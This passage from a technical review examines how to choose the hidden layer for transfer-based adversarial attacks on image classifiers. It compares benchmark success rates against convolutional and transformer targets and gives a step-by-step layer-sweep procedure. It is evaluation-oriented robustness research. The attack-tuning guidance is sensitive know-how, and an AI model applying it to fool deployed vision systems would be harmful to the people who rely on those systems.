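The class detectors of Inkawhich and colleagues could also be used to choose a layer from the surrogate alone, by attacking the layer just before the detectors' scores begin to track the network's output. With ten classes and 14 depths, this takes 140 small detectors and labelled images to train them. It assumes that a coincidence seen in three convolutional networks holds for others. It also picks one layer per network, although the best layer changes with the objective. On a transformer, the chosen layer would depend on which tokens the detectors read. The class token barely changes in the first half of the network, so detectors trained on it would begin to track the output only at late layers, whatever the patch tokens contain.

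Copying the layer from an earlier paper is common and takes no extra work. Luo and colleagues took their layers from two earlier feature-level attacks. They ran a sweep on Inception-v3, which supported the copied layer, but did not run one on their other three surrogates. They also used the same 1,000 images as the earlier papers. If those papers chose their layers using these images and similar targets, the copied layers have the same selection bias.

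A copied layer was also chosen for particular weights. In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues recommend switching to the newer ResNet weights in the torchvision library, which were trained with stronger augmentation. Training can change which layer is best, so a layer chosen on the old weights needs checking on the new ones.

Copying a layer choice from published work looks riskiest for transformers. Pulfer and colleagues attacked a small DINOv2 transformer at different layers and measured the damage to classification and segmentation heads built on the same network. Attacks on the last layer were the strongest, and attacks on the middle layers were the weakest. The last layer's result is unsurprising because the heads take their input directly from it, and the test doesn't cover unrelated targets. But an evaluator who copied a middle layer from the convolutional literature would have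 badly underestimated the danger to systems built on this model.

Zheng and colleagues instead choose the layer based on the surrogate. They attack the first block and go on to deeper ones only if that doesn't move the tokens enough. This needs no second model, but it assumes that tokens which move easily in the surrogate also matter in the target. That is plausible for fine-tuned copies of the surrogate, the case they designed the method for, but the MAE results make it doubtful for unrelated targets.

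Attacking several layers at once makes one bad choice of layer matter less, but the attacker still has to choose the set. A greedy search for five layers among 16 candidates takes 16 + 15 + 14 + 13 + 12 = 70 attack runs, compared with 16 to choose a single layer. Detector-based attacks also need detectors at all five layers.

The extra layers help when the attacker lacks the target's training data. Inkawhich and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on separate images, with 15 broad classes each, ten in common. Attacks from this ResNet-50 reached the chosen class 45.8% of the time with one layer and 61.9% with five. One layer gave 60.8% when both networks had the same training images, so the added layers roughly made up for the missing data. On a plain transformer, five block outputs would contain much of the same information, so it probably makes more sense to combine different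 signals, such as keys and queries.

### How choosing on the test targets inflates success

Many papers sweep the layers on the same targets that appear in their main results and then report the best layer. This overstates what an attacker without access to the target would achieve.

One is chance. Suppose that K layers are equally good, with a true success rate p, and that the experimenter measures each on n images. The measured rates scatter around p, and the highest of them exceeds it by roughly

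$$c_K \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where c_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables, about 1.7 for 14 layers. With 1,000 images and a true rate of 50%, the best layer would seem to succeed 52.7% of the time. For a targeted attack with a true rate of 2%, the result would be about 2.75%, more than a third too high. The real inflation is smaller, because experimenters use the same images at every layer and the errors partly move together.

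The other reason is that a layer can suit the particular targets in the test, which testing on more images doesn't fix. ILA's tables give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Huang and colleagues report results for both the rule's layer and the best layer for each target, and with I-FGSM as the baseline the two differ by at most 1.3 points. In their ImageNet comparison with TAP, however, they report results only for the best layer. ILA won by 4.3 and 5.2 points on the two targets, so selection probably explains some but not all of the margin.

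Li and colleagues tested different positions for their perturbation decay on the same targets as in their main results, which an attacker without access to those targets could not do. But the results varied little enough with position that an attacker who picked any of the first eleven blindly would still have beaten the best rival, which averaged 47.0%.

The result for Wang and colleagues' noise attack on ViT-B/16 is less certain. The attack beat the plain momentum attack by only 2.75 points on the same seven targets used to choose the best block, so some of that gain may come from choosing the block on those targets.

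### Feature-level attacks in the 2026 benchmark

In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues test over a hundred attacks under the same conditions. The table gives untargeted success rates for attacks using a ResNet-50 surrogate, averaged from the review's full results over three convolutional targets (VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

| Attack | What it does | Convolutional | Transformer |
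|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | attacks the class scores | 50% | 23% |
| ILA | enlarges an earlier attack's change at one layer | 56% | 25% |
| FIA | suppresses important features at one layer | 59% | 25% |
| Neuron attribution | the same, with a different measure of importance | 53% | 31% |
| Perturbation decay | shrinks the change at one layer, attacks the class scores | 82% | 61% |
| P2FA | perturbs features several times, then finds matching pixels | 93% | 69% |
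| BFA | suppresses the surrogate's own features, strengthens others | 90% | 74% |
| L2T | learns which image transformations to apply | 93% | 80% |
| MEF | looks for flat regions of the loss | 94% | 82% |
| DRA | fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking | 97% | 82% |
| OPS | combines transformations with random perturbations | 99% | 95% |

The older feature-level attacks are barely better than momentum on transformer targets. The newer ones do nearly as well as the other families on convolutional targets but still do worse on transformers. Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between families, because an attacker can combine the methods and many of the strongest attacks average the gradient over many altered copies of the image, which requires far more computation.

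The feature-augmentation attack, which adds noise to a hidden layer, averaged 64% on the convolutional targets and 40% on the transformers, almost the same as random resizing and padding at 65% and 41%. The paper that introduced the attack had found it about ten points better, averaged over eight surrogates.

Much of the advantage of attacking a hidden layer also disappears when the rest of the attack is strong. In the 2023 benchmark by Li and colleagues, target accuracy averaged over ten surrogates was 91.6% under plain I-FGSM and 72.7% when neuron attribution was added. A stronger optimiser, which combines momentum with random noise, resizing, shifting and dropped patches, lowered accuracy to 42.4% on its own and 42.6% with neuron attribution. Adding FIA to this optimiser made the attack much weaker, leaving accuracy at 54.1%. A sweep with a weak optimiser can therefore find a "best layer"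 whose benefit disappears in a realistic attack.

The ranking changes again for targeted attacks. BFA reached the chosen class at most 4.2% of the time on the three convolutional targets, while clean feature mixup did so 47% to 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on the final scores, but in their table a method that fine-tunes the image at a middle layer did worse on all three targets than one that simply raises the chosen class's score.

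The review's protocol fixes the images, the budget of 16/255, the number of steps (ten, or 300 for targeted attacks), the optimiser for most families and the list of targets. It doesn't fix the layer or how to choose one, so the layer remains a setting in each attack's code. The feature-level comparison also uses a single surrogate.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) compares several of the same attacks from three surrogates, using their designers' recommended settings. P2FA came first among these attacks with ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, averaging 83.4% and 90.6% over nine networks, including the surrogate. With VGG-16 it averaged 67.5%, behind BFA at 78.9% and perturbation decay at 79.3%. P2FA's recommended layer may be a poor choice for VGG-16, or the attack may depend on something particular to ResNets. Finding out which would require a layer sweep for each surrogate.

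Shaar and colleagues' own attack avoids having to choose a layer by changing an image's compressed code in an image generator's autoencoder and attacking the class scores. With ResNet-50 as the source model, it fooled ViT-B/16 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for BFA. However, it enforces the pixel budget only through a penalty, so some pixels may exceed the limit.

### A sweep procedure

1. **Fix everything except the layer.** Settle the exact surrogate weights, the attacker's goal, the objective, the budget and the number of steps. Use a strong optimiser with input augmentation from the start.
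2. **List the candidates.** Include the output of every block, the first convolution or patch embedding, and the class scores. For a transformer, add the queries, keys and values.
3. **Split the images and the models.** Set aside at least 500 images for selection and use different ones for the final test. Choose held-out models from several families, with at least one transformer, and one adversarially trained network if the target might be robust. Keep the target out of this group.
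4. **Tune the other settings at each depth.** A noise level or decay factor that suits one layer can ruin the attack at the next.
5. **Run the sweep.** Average transfer success over the held-out models, and resample the images to see which differences between layers exceed chance.
6. **Estimate the price of not knowing the target.** Leave out each held-out model in turn, choose the layer from the remaining models, and record how far this falls short of the best layer for the model left out.
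7. **Choose one layer and write it down.** If several neighbouring layers are about equally good, take one in the middle of the group, where a small shift in the curve does least harm.
8. **Test once on the target.** Save the adversarial images as ordinary image files, which rounds the pixel values, and apply the target's own resizing and cropping. In the 2023 benchmark, that preprocessing alone raised average accuracy under an I-FGSM attack from 86.2% to 87.8%.
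9. **Sweep the target separately.** Report the best layer in hindsight as the worst case, next to the result for the layer chosen in step 7.
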